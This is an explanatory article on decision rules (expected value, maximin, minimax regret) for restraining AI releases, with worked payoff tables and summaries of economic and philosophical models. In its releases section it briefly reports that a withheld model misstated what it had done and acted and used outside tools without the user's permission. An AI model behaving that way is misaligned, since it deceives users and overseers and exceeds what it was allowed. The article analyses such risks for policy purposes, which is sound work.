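# Minimax versus expected-value reasoning when deciding to restrain an AI in advance

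## The decision to restrain an AI before it does harm

Restraining an AI system in advance means limiting it before it has caused the harm the limit is meant to prevent. A company may keep a finished model off the market. A government may cap how large the next model can be or how fast its developers can build it. A monitoring program may stop a model from deleting a customer's files. Each decision relies on a forecast, and a wrong forecast can lead to restraining a harmless model or failing to restrain a harmful one.

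Decision theory, the study of choice under incomplete knowledge, supplies several rules for acting on such forecasts. The most familiar is expected-value reasoning, in which the decision maker multiplies each gain and loss by its probability and compares the totals for each option. In minimax reasoning, the decision maker ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Other rules lie between these two. People who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree about releasing it because they apply different rules.

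### Releases, caps and blocked actions

The most visible way to restrain an AI is to withhold its release. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but less honest about what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI found these problems in internal testing, before any customer had used the model, and gave up the gain in capability to avoid a harm whose size nobody had measured.

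A cap works earlier, by limiting the scale of development, such as the computing power used in training, or its speed. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted a speed limit in November 2026. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

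Anthropic announced a six-week delay at the same time, but press accounts differed on what it had delayed. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new models. Parekh described a later start to pre-training, the long first stage of building a model. The difference matters for safety because a finished but unreleased model still exists and the company's staff can use it, while a model whose training has not begun cannot hurt anyone.

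The smallest restraint is a block on a single action. A runtime limit, or guardrail, is an automatic check that allows or blocks an AI system's action before the system carries it out. If GPT-6.1 Astra had gone on sale, a guardrail could have stopped it from calling an outside service without permission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as a priority research on using non-agentic AI systems (ones that do not act on their own) as safer guardrails for agents. A company decides on a release a few times a year, while a guardrail may have to check thousands of actions a day, usually with no person watching. Both decisions pose the same problem, which is how to weigh the benefit of allowing something harmless against the damage from allowing something harmful without knowing which it is.

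### Why the choice is hard

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can run a copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can recall these models once they are released, and that their safeguards are easier to remove. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can still switch it off, but that does not undo what the model has already done.

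The probability of harm is also in dispute. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who saw a dangerously widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. Such testimony is evidence, but it does not provide a probability that other experts would accept, and the same model has no earlier releases in which to count failures.

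Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to the idea of a fixed chance of disaster, which he compares to rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". In his view, the risk depends on how developers train, test and guard their systems. If so, a decision should be based on the risk of a particular model under a particular release plan rather than on a single figure for "the risk of AI".

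Waiting also postpones the large gains that Amodei expects AI to bring in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty. Policymakers may learn less from the delay than they hope, because capabilities change quickly and evidence about their effects accumulates slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive proof may leave society exposed.

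### Options, states and payoffs

Comparing decision rules requires a common way to write down the problem. The standard one comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who explained it with an omelet in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. The cook has three options: break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The states are the possible ways the world may be, only one of which is true. Here, the egg is either good or rotten. Each option has a consequence in each state. Breaking the egg into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten. Using the saucer leaves a saucer to wash in both states, but saves the five good eggs if the sixth is rotten.

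A payoff is a number that measures how good a consequence is. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) uses C for the set of options, S for the set of states, and w(c, s) for the payoff, or welfare, of option c in state s. The decision maker has to list the states in S beforehand, so the calculation leaves out any danger that nobody thought to list, whichever decision rule is used.

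Under risk, in the technical sense, the decision maker knows the probability of each state, as with a roulette wheel. Under Knightian uncertainty, the decision maker can list the outcomes but cannot give their probabilities. Dominitz and Manski treat "ambiguity" and "deep uncertainty" as other names for Knightian uncertainty.

Here is an AI release in this form. The units are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

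| Option | Model is safe | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | +100 | −1000 |
| Limited release | +70 | −60 |
| Hold | −10 | −10 |

Suppose that limited release means giving access to a group of vetted customers and monitoring them closely. This gives up some of the benefit but contains most of the damage if the model turns out to be dangerous. Holding has a loss of 10 in either state, because the release is delayed whether or not the model is dangerous. The table leaves out anything the developer might learn while holding, and treats danger as a fact about the finished model that the developer does not know. Amodei's point about safeguards is reflected in the middle row, where a more careful plan cuts the loss from the same dangerous model from 1000 to 60.

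Decision theorists broadly agree that one should discard dominated options, and this step comes before any of the rules. An option is dominated if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. If the developer could also hold the model in a more expensive way, at −20 in both states, the hold option in the table would dominate it. None of the three options in the table is dominated. Release now is best if the model is safe, hold is best if it is dangerous, and limited release beats each of the others in one state.

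### What each rule recommends

The expected-value rule needs a probability p(s) for each state. The decision maker chooses the option c with the largest value of

Σ p(s) · w(c, s), summed over all states s.

If the chance of danger is 1%, the expected value of releasing now is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1000 = 89. Limited release is worth 0.99 × 70 − 0.01 × 60 = 68.7, and holding is worth −10. A developer who maximizes expected value therefore releases now. Under the same rule, the developer restrains the system when the expected losses from going ahead exceed the expected gains. At a 1% chance of danger, the expected losses are 10 and the expected gains are 99.

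The worst-case rule does without probabilities. For each option the decision maker finds the lowest payoff across the states, then takes the option for which this lowest payoff is highest:

choose c to maximize min over s of w(c, s).

The worst outcomes are −1000 for releasing the model now, −60 for a limited release and −10 for holding it back, so a developer who follows the minimax rule holds it back.

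This rule is called maximin when outcomes are recorded as payoffs, because it selects the option with the largest minimum payoff, and minimax when they are recorded as losses, because it selects the option with the smallest maximum loss. A loss is a payoff multiplied by −1, and as *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* notes, the choice between the two forms is a convention. The options in the release table have maximum losses of 1000, 60 and 10. The smallest is 10, so the answer is again to hold.

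Minimax regret is a different rule, despite the name. The regret of an option in a given state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state:

regret(c, s) = max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s), where d runs over all the options.

The decision maker chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the model is safe, the best choice in hindsight was to release it now, with a value of 100, so limited release has a regret of 30 and holding has a regret of 110. If the model is dangerous, the best choice was to hold it, with a value of −10, so limited release has a regret of 50 and releasing now has a regret of 990. A developer who follows this rule chooses limited release because its regret is at most 50.

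| Option | Expected value at 1% danger | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | **89** | −1000 | 990 |
| Limited release | 68.7 | −60 | **50** |
| Hold | −10 | **−10** | 110 |

The same table therefore gives three different answers. Manski (2026) remarks in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, though the two agree only in special cases. The bottom row shows why they can differ. Maximin considers only the payoff of −10 from holding a safe model. Minimax regret treats this excessive caution as an error and assigns it a regret of 110, because the developer could have had 100.

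The rules also require different inputs. Maximin requires only a ranking of the worst outcomes, which people may be able to agree on when they agree on little else. Minimax regret requires the size of the differences between payoffs, so someone has to decide how much worse a disaster is than a delay. Expected value requires those differences and the probabilities, and experts dispute the probability of danger most.

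Manski shows that when a planner can give one treatment to part of a population and another to the rest, minimax regret favors dividing the population between them, while the maximin choice does not change. Randomizing has a similar effect here. If the developer chooses limited release with probability 11/13 and hold with probability 2/13, the largest expected regret falls from 50 to about 42. A regulator seems unlikely to defend a release decided by lottery, so the verdicts above assume that the developer chooses a single option.

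### Knight, Wald and Savage

The distinction between risk and uncertainty goes back to the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for measurable uncertainty, where the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar cases is known, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group. A new kind of AI model fits the second description fairly well. Knight thought that a person who considers a single case on its own still expresses an estimate as odds and acts on it, so the distinction makes no difference to how that person acts.

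Abraham Wald introduced the worst-case rule to statistics. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) recounts that he proposed it in 1939 for cases in which the statistician prefers not to assume any prior probabilities. By 1945 he was presenting a statistical decision as a game against Nature. A statistician who has no idea what Nature will do might reasonably act as if it were an opponent, even though it is not. Wald defended the rule mildly, calling it reasonable when a prior distribution does not exist or is unknown, and he valued it largely for the theorems it helped him prove. The political philosopher John Rawls later proposed conditions under which maximin is the sensible choice.

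Savage reviewed Wald's work in 1951 and thought the rule far too pessimistic. He restated it in terms of regret, creating the minimax regret rule. He called regret "loss", so "minimax rule" in his writings means the regret rule. Savage later illustrated the pessimism of Wald's version with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it costs 1 unit for certain. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury valued at −10 if it is not. A person who follows Wald's version throws the ladder away however many tests suggest that it is sound, because using it always leaves some possibility of injury.

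The release table has the same feature. Suppose a developer has a safety test that misses one dangerous model in a hundred and wrongly fails one safe model in twenty, and plans to release whatever passes and hold whatever fails. If the model is dangerous, the plan's expected payoff is 0.99 × (−10) + 0.01 × (−1000) = −19.9. This is worse than the −10 from holding, so under maximin the developer ignores the test and holds. The plan's largest expected regret is only 9.9, compared with 50 for limited release, so under minimax regret the developer runs the test and acts on the result. For AI developers who spend heavily on evaluations, this is a serious objection to the pure worst-case rule, at least where the test is good and the alternative is to hold indefinitely.

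Savage himself preferred a third rule, maximizing subjective expected utility. In his 1954 book he proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if maximizing expected value, with personal probabilities and a personal scale of value, or utility. On this view, Knightian uncertainty is not a separate condition, because a consistent person always has some probability in mind, even for an event that has never happened.

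Savage saw that expected-value reasoning gives no answer when several people must act together and their probabilities differ, roughly as on a safety board or in a government. He suggested that such a group use a version of the regret rule and choose the act that minimizes the largest loss any member expects, by that member's own probabilities. Later rules that use a whole set of probabilities have a similar form. He acknowledged that the number of members who hold an opinion doesn't affect the result, and that members have a reason to misstate what they believe. By the second edition of his book, in 1972, he had lost faith in minimax rules as a tool for statistics and counted them among the field's "ill-founded" devices. Dominitz and Manski, by contrast, still recommend minimax regret for decisions in which nobody can give a credible probability.

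## Expected-value triggers for a pause

Under the expected-value rule, a developer restrains a model when the probability of danger exceeds a threshold set by the payoffs. People who disagree about the exact probability can still agree on what to do if their estimates fall on the same side of that threshold.

### Break-even probabilities

Let p be the probability that the model in the release table is dangerous. The expected values of the three options are then:

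- Release now: 100(1 − p) − 1000p = 100 − 1100p
- Limited release: 70(1 − p) − 60p = 70 − 130p
- Hold: −10

Release now and limited release have the same expected value when 100 − 1100p = 70 − 130p, which gives p = 30/970, or about 3.1%. Limited release and holding have the same expected value when p = 80/130, or about 61.5%. A developer who maximizes expected value therefore releases the model in full below 3.1%, gives it only to vetted customers between 3.1% and 61.5%, and holds it above 61.5%.

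The same calculation works for any bold option and any cautious one. Let G be what the bold option gains over the cautious one if the model is safe, and L what it loses by comparison if the model is dangerous. The bold option is better when (1 − p)G > pL, which means

p < G / (G + L).

Comparing release now with limited release gives a G of 30 and an L of 940. Comparing limited release with holding gives a G of 80 and an L of 50.

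If one member of a safety board puts the chance of danger at 5% and another puts it at 50%, they don't need to resolve the disagreement, because both estimates lead to limited release. They would need to resolve a disagreement between 1% and 5%, because full release is the better choice only below 3.1%. The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If the loss from fully releasing a dangerous model is 10,000 instead of 1000, the threshold drops to 0.3%. When losses have a fat tail, meaning that extreme ones are rare but not negligible, the threshold depends on the size of this loss, which is the figure in the table that people know least about.

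### The value of learning before release

So far, holding has meant losing 10 units and learning nothing. Suppose instead that a few months of testing reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous, and that the developer then releases a safe model and shelves a dangerous one. A safe model now brings 100 − 10 = 90, and a dangerous one still costs 10. Holding is worth

90(1 − p) − 10p = 90 − 100p.

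Holding now has a higher expected value than limited release at every value of p, and a higher expected value than immediate release once p exceeds 1%. The threshold for holding has fallen from 61.5% to 1%.

| Chance of danger | Release now | Limited release | Hold, learn nothing | Hold, learn the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 68.7 | −10 | 89 |
| 2% | 78 | 67.4 | −10 | 88 |
| 10% | −10 | 57 | −10 | 80 |
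| 50% | −450 | 5 | −10 | 40 |

Option value is what a decision maker gains by keeping a choice open until more evidence arrives. At a 10% chance of danger, the developer's best expected value is 57 without learning and 80 with it, so the option to wait and learn is worth 23. The developer still maximizes expected value and is no more afraid of disaster than before. Waiting adds value because the developer can end a hold at any time but cannot undo the damage from a release.

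Real tests are less conclusive. Suppose that holding settles the question with probability q and otherwise teaches the developer nothing. When p is below 3.1%, so that full release is the next best choice, holding loses 10 units for certain and avoids a loss of 1000 with probability pq, so it is worthwhile only if pq is greater than 1%. At a 2% chance of danger, holding must have a better than even chance of settling the question. Anyone who proposes a pause on expected-value grounds therefore has to explain what people will learn or make safer during it.

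### Bostrom's models of when to launch

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2026), applies expected-value reasoning to whether and when to launch an AI far more capable than people. It measures the payoffs in years of life for people now alive. Bostrom prefers to compare such a launch to risky surgery for a fatal illness, rather than to Russian roulette as some writers do, because about 170,000 people die every day without such an AI.

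His simplest model has two options, launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

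(1 − x) · 1400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. This is the break-even formula again, with G = 1360 and L = 40. The general version is

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are weights for the quality of life before and after. The high cutoff depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the launch adds only 20 years to each life, the formula gives 33% at equal quality of life, and 67% if life becomes twice as good.

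A launch can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and falls by a fraction g each year. Bostrom writes r = −ln(1 − g) for the corresponding continuous rate, and the best delay is

t* = (1/r) · ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

or no delay if this comes out negative. In effect, the formula compares the safety gained in one more year with the 2.5% of people who die during that year and miss the launch. Waiting stops paying once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). With an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

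| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 2% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favor an early launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 2% a year, waiting a year lowers it by about 1 percentage point. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, which matters only in the half of cases where the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is about 1.25 points. If the risk falls by 90% a year, nearly all of it is gone within two years, and waiting longer gains little. The best delay is longest at rates in between. When the initial risk is low, it is usually best to launch at once. At 5%, for example, a delay is worthwhile only if the risk falls by more than about 37% a year. If the risk is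 extremely high and hardly falls, the best choice is never to launch.

Bostrom describes the best delays as mostly modest, but some of them are sensitive to how people value time. In his formula, discounting future years at 3% a year lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years at 10% progress, and from zero to about 22 years at 2% progress. If life after the launch is also twice as good, these delays shrink to 6.7 years and zero. Bostrom also tests the assumption that a 1,400-year life is worth 35 times as much as a 40-year one. If each extra year counts for somewhat less than the one before, the best delays become longer, but not drastically.

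In a later version of the model, safety progress is no longer steady. Bostrom expects it to be fastest in the first months after the system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. The model places all the risk of an AI catastrophe at launch, but a finished system inside a company may already be dangerous.

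Another version adds tests. The decision maker starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, and runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time, so the tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best policy is to launch early after a run of passes and keep waiting after failures, which does better on average than any pause of fixed length. The improvement is another example of option value, which, as Bostrom notes, exists only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

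The formulas also leave out the ways a pause can backfire, such as driving development into less cooperative countries. Partly for that reason, Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Objections to counting only the living

Most critics of the paper accept its arithmetic but object to the payoffs it uses. Bostrom counts only people who already exist, a stance philosophers call person-affecting. On this view, extinction takes about 40 years of life from each living person, and the loss of all later generations adds nothing. Critics replied that living people care about more than their own lifespans, since they also want their children to live and humanity to continue.

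Bostrom expects the effects of affection between generations to roughly cancel out, since grandparents may prefer a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren and young people may prefer an earlier one for the sake of their parents. Nothing similar offsets a wish for humanity to survive. In discussion with his critics, he said that he does not think the person-affecting stance is correct all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible mixed view and so is worth working out separately. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations.

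In the go/no-go model, the highest risk an expected-value planner would accept depends heavily on what the planner counts as a loss. Suppose the planner values humanity's survival at a further K years of life for each living person, with or without a launch. The condition for launching becomes (1 − x)(1400 + K) > 40 + K, so x has to be below 1360/(1400 + K). If K is 12,200, the cutoff falls from 97% to 10%.

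A footnote in the paper allows x to stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. Another critic pointed out that the go/no-go model then gives the same value to two outcomes: a 97% chance that everyone dies, and the certain death of 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has a reason to think the first is worse, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

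Bostrom replied that the model only shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out how benefits are distributed and the declining value of extra years, though his later models account for some of this. He also argued that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if their outcomes are the same by every measure. Although a random selection gives everyone the same chance, it leaves people with very unequal lives, which some egalitarians would count against it.

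The critic answered that the same restatement works against the later models, whatever level of risk they permit. In the 5% row of the table above, the launch goes ahead at a risk of 32%, which counts the same in the model as the certain death of about a third of humanity. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing is a reason to reject the restated plan, but it does not make the original gamble acceptable. The distinction also depends on something that a total of life-years leaves out, which supports the critics' broader point that such a total is too narrow a basis for the decision.

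### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) measures the gains from AI mainly in consumption. He imagines an AI that makes the economy grow at a rate g each year but carries a yearly risk δ of human extinction. Society decides how many years, T, to run it. Consumption per person rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity survives is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that the survivors keep the higher consumption forever.

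If u(c) is the utility a person gets from consumption c, and u′(c) is the utility of a little more, society should keep running the AI until

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, expressed in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, because people value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. One more year of AI adds g to consumption but risks lives, an expected loss of δ · v(c). It is worthwhile as long as g is larger than that loss.

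Suppose that growth is 10% a year and the yearly risk is 1%. The ratio g/δ is 10, so society runs the AI until v(c) has risen from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on the curvature of utility, which Jones calls γ and which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At γ = 1, utility is logarithmic. With today's consumption set at 1, v(c) = 6 + ln c, so consumption has to rise to e⁴, about 55 times its present level, which takes 40 years and involves a 33% chance of extinction. At γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, and consumption only has to rise by 57%. Society stops after 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction. At γ = 3, it stops after 2.4 years, with a 2% chance.

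The risk estimate matters just as much. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should not run the AI at all. Jones says both risk figures are made up for illustration.

When γ is greater than 1, utility has an upper limit, however much people consume. Jones shows what this implies in a second model, in which society accepts a one-time risk of extinction in return for a permanent improvement. The table gives the highest risk worth taking when baseline growth is 2% a year.

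| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At γ = 3, even infinite wealth does not justify a 3% chance of extinction, but doubling life expectancy to 200 years justifies a chance of about one in four. The limit on the value of wealth doesn't apply to longer lives, because they are measured in the same units as the lives at risk. This explains much of the difference between Jones's more cautious results and Bostrom's 97%, since all of Bostrom's gains come from longer and better lives.

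Jones also acknowledges the problem that Bostrom's critics raised. The planner in these models treats a 10% chance of extinction as exactly as bad as the death of 10% of the population, and Jones notes that people who think the chance of extinction is worse might want lower cutoffs.

Jones leaves out the possibility of making the AI safer before using it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds this possibility and assumes ordinary growth of 2% a year when the AI is off. Ordinary growth makes the AI less necessary, and in one case it shortens the best period of use from 37 years to 15. Houlden also considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI growth of 30% a year. The pause raises the value of the future only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. The gain is 3.27%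 in the best case, while in some other cases the pause lowers the value by around 0.4%.

Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause and at first found that most cases justified no pause. In August 2025 he reported that an error in the code had made it find local optima instead of global ones. Such a search can settle on no pause because a short one would be worse, even when a longer one would be better. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses in more cases, although the post still shows the original table. The finding that only a narrow set of assumptions justifies a pause is therefore unreliable.

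### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In Houlden's model, pausing makes the AI safer, but nobody learns whether it was dangerous to begin with. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) study that learning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back, and the damage continues. Each year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely.

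A planner should adopt the technology in a given sector when

extra output now > μ · λ · η · (lasting loss).

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The lasting loss is the discounted value of the output a stuck sector would lose and the damage it would suffer. As μ falls, the right-hand side shrinks and more sectors pass the test, starting with those where the potential damage is smallest. The best path is therefore gradual, even though this planner is risk-neutral. As in the release table, caution is worthwhile because the damage may be irreversible and evidence arrives with time.

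In the paper's numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors that have adopted the new technology get stuck with it. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability is still about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves at 3.8%. Faster improvement slows adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when something goes wrong, and because distant output becomes so valuable that a short delay hardly matters. These periods are long partly because the new technology begins no better than the old one, so at first there is nothing to gain from adopting it. An AI that is already much more productive would pass the test sooner.

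Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In the release table, a company that collects all the gains but bears a tenth of the losses would replace −1000 with −100 and −60 with −6. It would then release the AI model in full at any probability of danger up to about 24%, whereas a planner who counts everyone's losses would do so only up to 3.1%. A regulator who asks a company to apply an expected-value trigger therefore has to specify whose losses the company must count.

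Acemoglu and Lensman assume that time alone brings knowledge, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms come to light only through use. His model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, if the AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The probability of harm is μ. Full use in the first period reveals the truth, and if adoption is reversible, the planner can then stop. The value of adopting is

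b − μd + β(1 − μ)b,

where β is the weight given to the second period. This is positive when μ < (1 + β)b / (d + βb). (Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from its own payoff expression.) Without learning, the planner adopts only when μ < b/d. The payoffs for full release in the release table correspond to b = 100 and d = 1100. With β = 0.9, learning by doing raises the cutoff from 9.1% to 16.0%. A planner who puts the chance of harm at 12% expects to lose 32 in the first period and still adopts, because the chance of a good second period is worth 79.

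The results are more mixed when adoption is irreversible. A planner who would have adopted anyway slows down, because a mistake could not be undone. One who would otherwise have refused may adopt on a small scale to learn. If learning happens in the lab instead of through adoption, no planner has a reason to adopt to gain information, so irreversibility can only cause delay.

Which kind of learning applies depends on the harm. OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty in its own tests, so lab tests can reveal at least some of a model's faults. Gans argues that they work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change behavior once millions of people use it. His argument concerns harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which society would survive. It gives no reason to hurry to launch a system that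 might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from the launch.

For harms that a society can survive, a developer may learn as much from a small trial as from a full release. Suppose that a trial reveals whether the model is dangerous. If the model is safe, the developer then releases it to everyone, for a total payoff of 95 instead of 100. If it is dangerous, it still does harm during the trial, and the payoff is −60. The trial's expected payoff is therefore 95 − 155p, where p is the chance that the model is dangerous. If testing behind closed doors would reveal the same thing, the trial is the best option when p is between about 0.5% and 9.1%, and holding is best above that. If only real use reveals the danger, the developer learns nothing by holding, and the trial is better than holding until p reaches about 68%.

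## Worst-case rules and the cost of over-restriction

Break-even thresholds help only people who can roughly estimate how likely the danger is. A regulator without a trustworthy estimate may use maximin instead. In the release table's example, that regulator would hold the model back even after it passed a good safety test. Savage thought this made the rule far too pessimistic. Rawls, who did most to defend it outside statistics, also doubted that it suits most decisions, and tried to identify the ones it does suit.

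### When the worst case should decide

Rawls was thinking of people who must choose the basic principles of their society without knowing what position they will hold in it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he argued that maximin makes sense for them because three conditions hold together:

- They have no probabilities for the possible outcomes, or hardly trust the ones they have.
- They care very little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
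- The other options could lead to outcomes they could hardly accept.

People give up almost nothing by refusing a gamble that they can lose but cannot really win. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, compares such a gamble to a "negative freeroll".

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions. Under most forms of the principle, regulators should act against serious threats before the evidence is conclusive. Gardiner imagines a choice between option A, where you either receive $100 or get shot, and option B, where you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B is the sensible choice, because the extra $50 is trivial compared with the danger. If you knew that A almost always pays and that B almost always ends in the slap, A might be better.

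Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible. Without this requirement, anyone could block a technology by inventing a disaster. But dismissing a scenario as unrealistic means judging its probability to be very low, so the requirement reintroduces rough probabilities into a rule meant to work without them. On Sunstein's reading, people can sometimes recognize a trivial risk even when they cannot quantify a larger one.

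Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops met the conditions. In *Risk, uncertainty and nuclear power* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster applied similar reasoning to nuclear power. He judged that its worst consequence was worse than that of fossil fuel, which counts against nuclear power under maximin. Elster recommended acting as if the worst were certain to happen, provided that the options have equally good best outcomes. This proviso serves the same purpose as Rawls's condition on gains.

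Sunstein thinks the examples of nuclear power and modified crops look weaker in hindsight. Elster set aside sun, wind and water as "interesting side options", which Sunstein takes to be an unstated judgment of probability. Fossil fuel also has a severe worst case, climate change. A ranking of worst cases can be as fragile as a probability estimate, although it seems to assume less.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the standard environmental cases. It proposes that a few precautionary practices from navigation match those intuitions better, and questions whether these practices can be ranked by strength.

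### Sunstein's four objections

Sunstein considers four objections to maximin. The first and weakest is that the argument for maximin is trivial, because people should obviously pay $1 to remove an unknown risk of catastrophe. Sunstein replies that real policies rarely look like this. Eliminating the worst case for every pandemic risk might mean ordering people to stay at home day after day. So the serious question is whether to follow maximin when doing so requires large sacrifices, and anyone who says yes has to abandon Rawls's condition on gains.

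Economists raised a second objection against Rawls himself, that only someone infinitely risk-averse would follow maximin. Suppose option A has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. Option B has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Choosing B to avoid A's worst case seems absurd. Sunstein answers that the example includes probabilities, while the argument for maximin applies only when there are none.

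He concedes that the objection works when uncertainty is bounded, meaning that people know only the range in which a probability lies. If regulators know that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%, an unqualified maximin rule could still require them to eliminate it. A break-even calculation is often enough in such cases. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie anywhere between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worthwhile whatever the probabilities.

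A more basic objection is that Knightian uncertainty does not exist. The economist Milton Friedman, following Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because we can infer one from their choices. Sunstein points out that an observer could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, yet the dogs still face uncertainty. He also imagines an urn of 250 balls in an unknown mixture of blue and green. If you would win $1000 by drawing a blue ball and lose $1000 by drawing a green one, nobody could learn the mixture from your willingness to play.

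Sunstein is right that a choice can reveal a belief without showing that the belief has any basis. But a regulator still has to decide, and some decisions are hard to defend at any plausible probability. Withholding the model described in the release table, and learning nothing in the meantime, does worse on average than a limited release unless the chance of danger is above 61.5%. A regulator who withholds it still needs to explain why, even without stating a probability.

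Sunstein takes most seriously the objection that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often count past cases, and when they can't, they may still be able to put the risk of catastrophe between 1% and 5%. Gardiner's principle would then apply only to exotic cases. Sunstein largely accepts this, but adds that people are living with some exotic cases now.

Sunstein had been harsher four years earlier. In *Maximin* (2020), he called the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. He listed four situations in which the rule is attractive, but in two of them ordinary cost-benefit analysis may also support eliminating the worst case.

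### Comparing the worst case with the cost of avoiding it

Sunstein proposes asking how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, while another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin selects the first. That is a poor choice if the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters and the difference between 10 and 15 is large, but a good one if the extra unit of loss is a matter of life and death.

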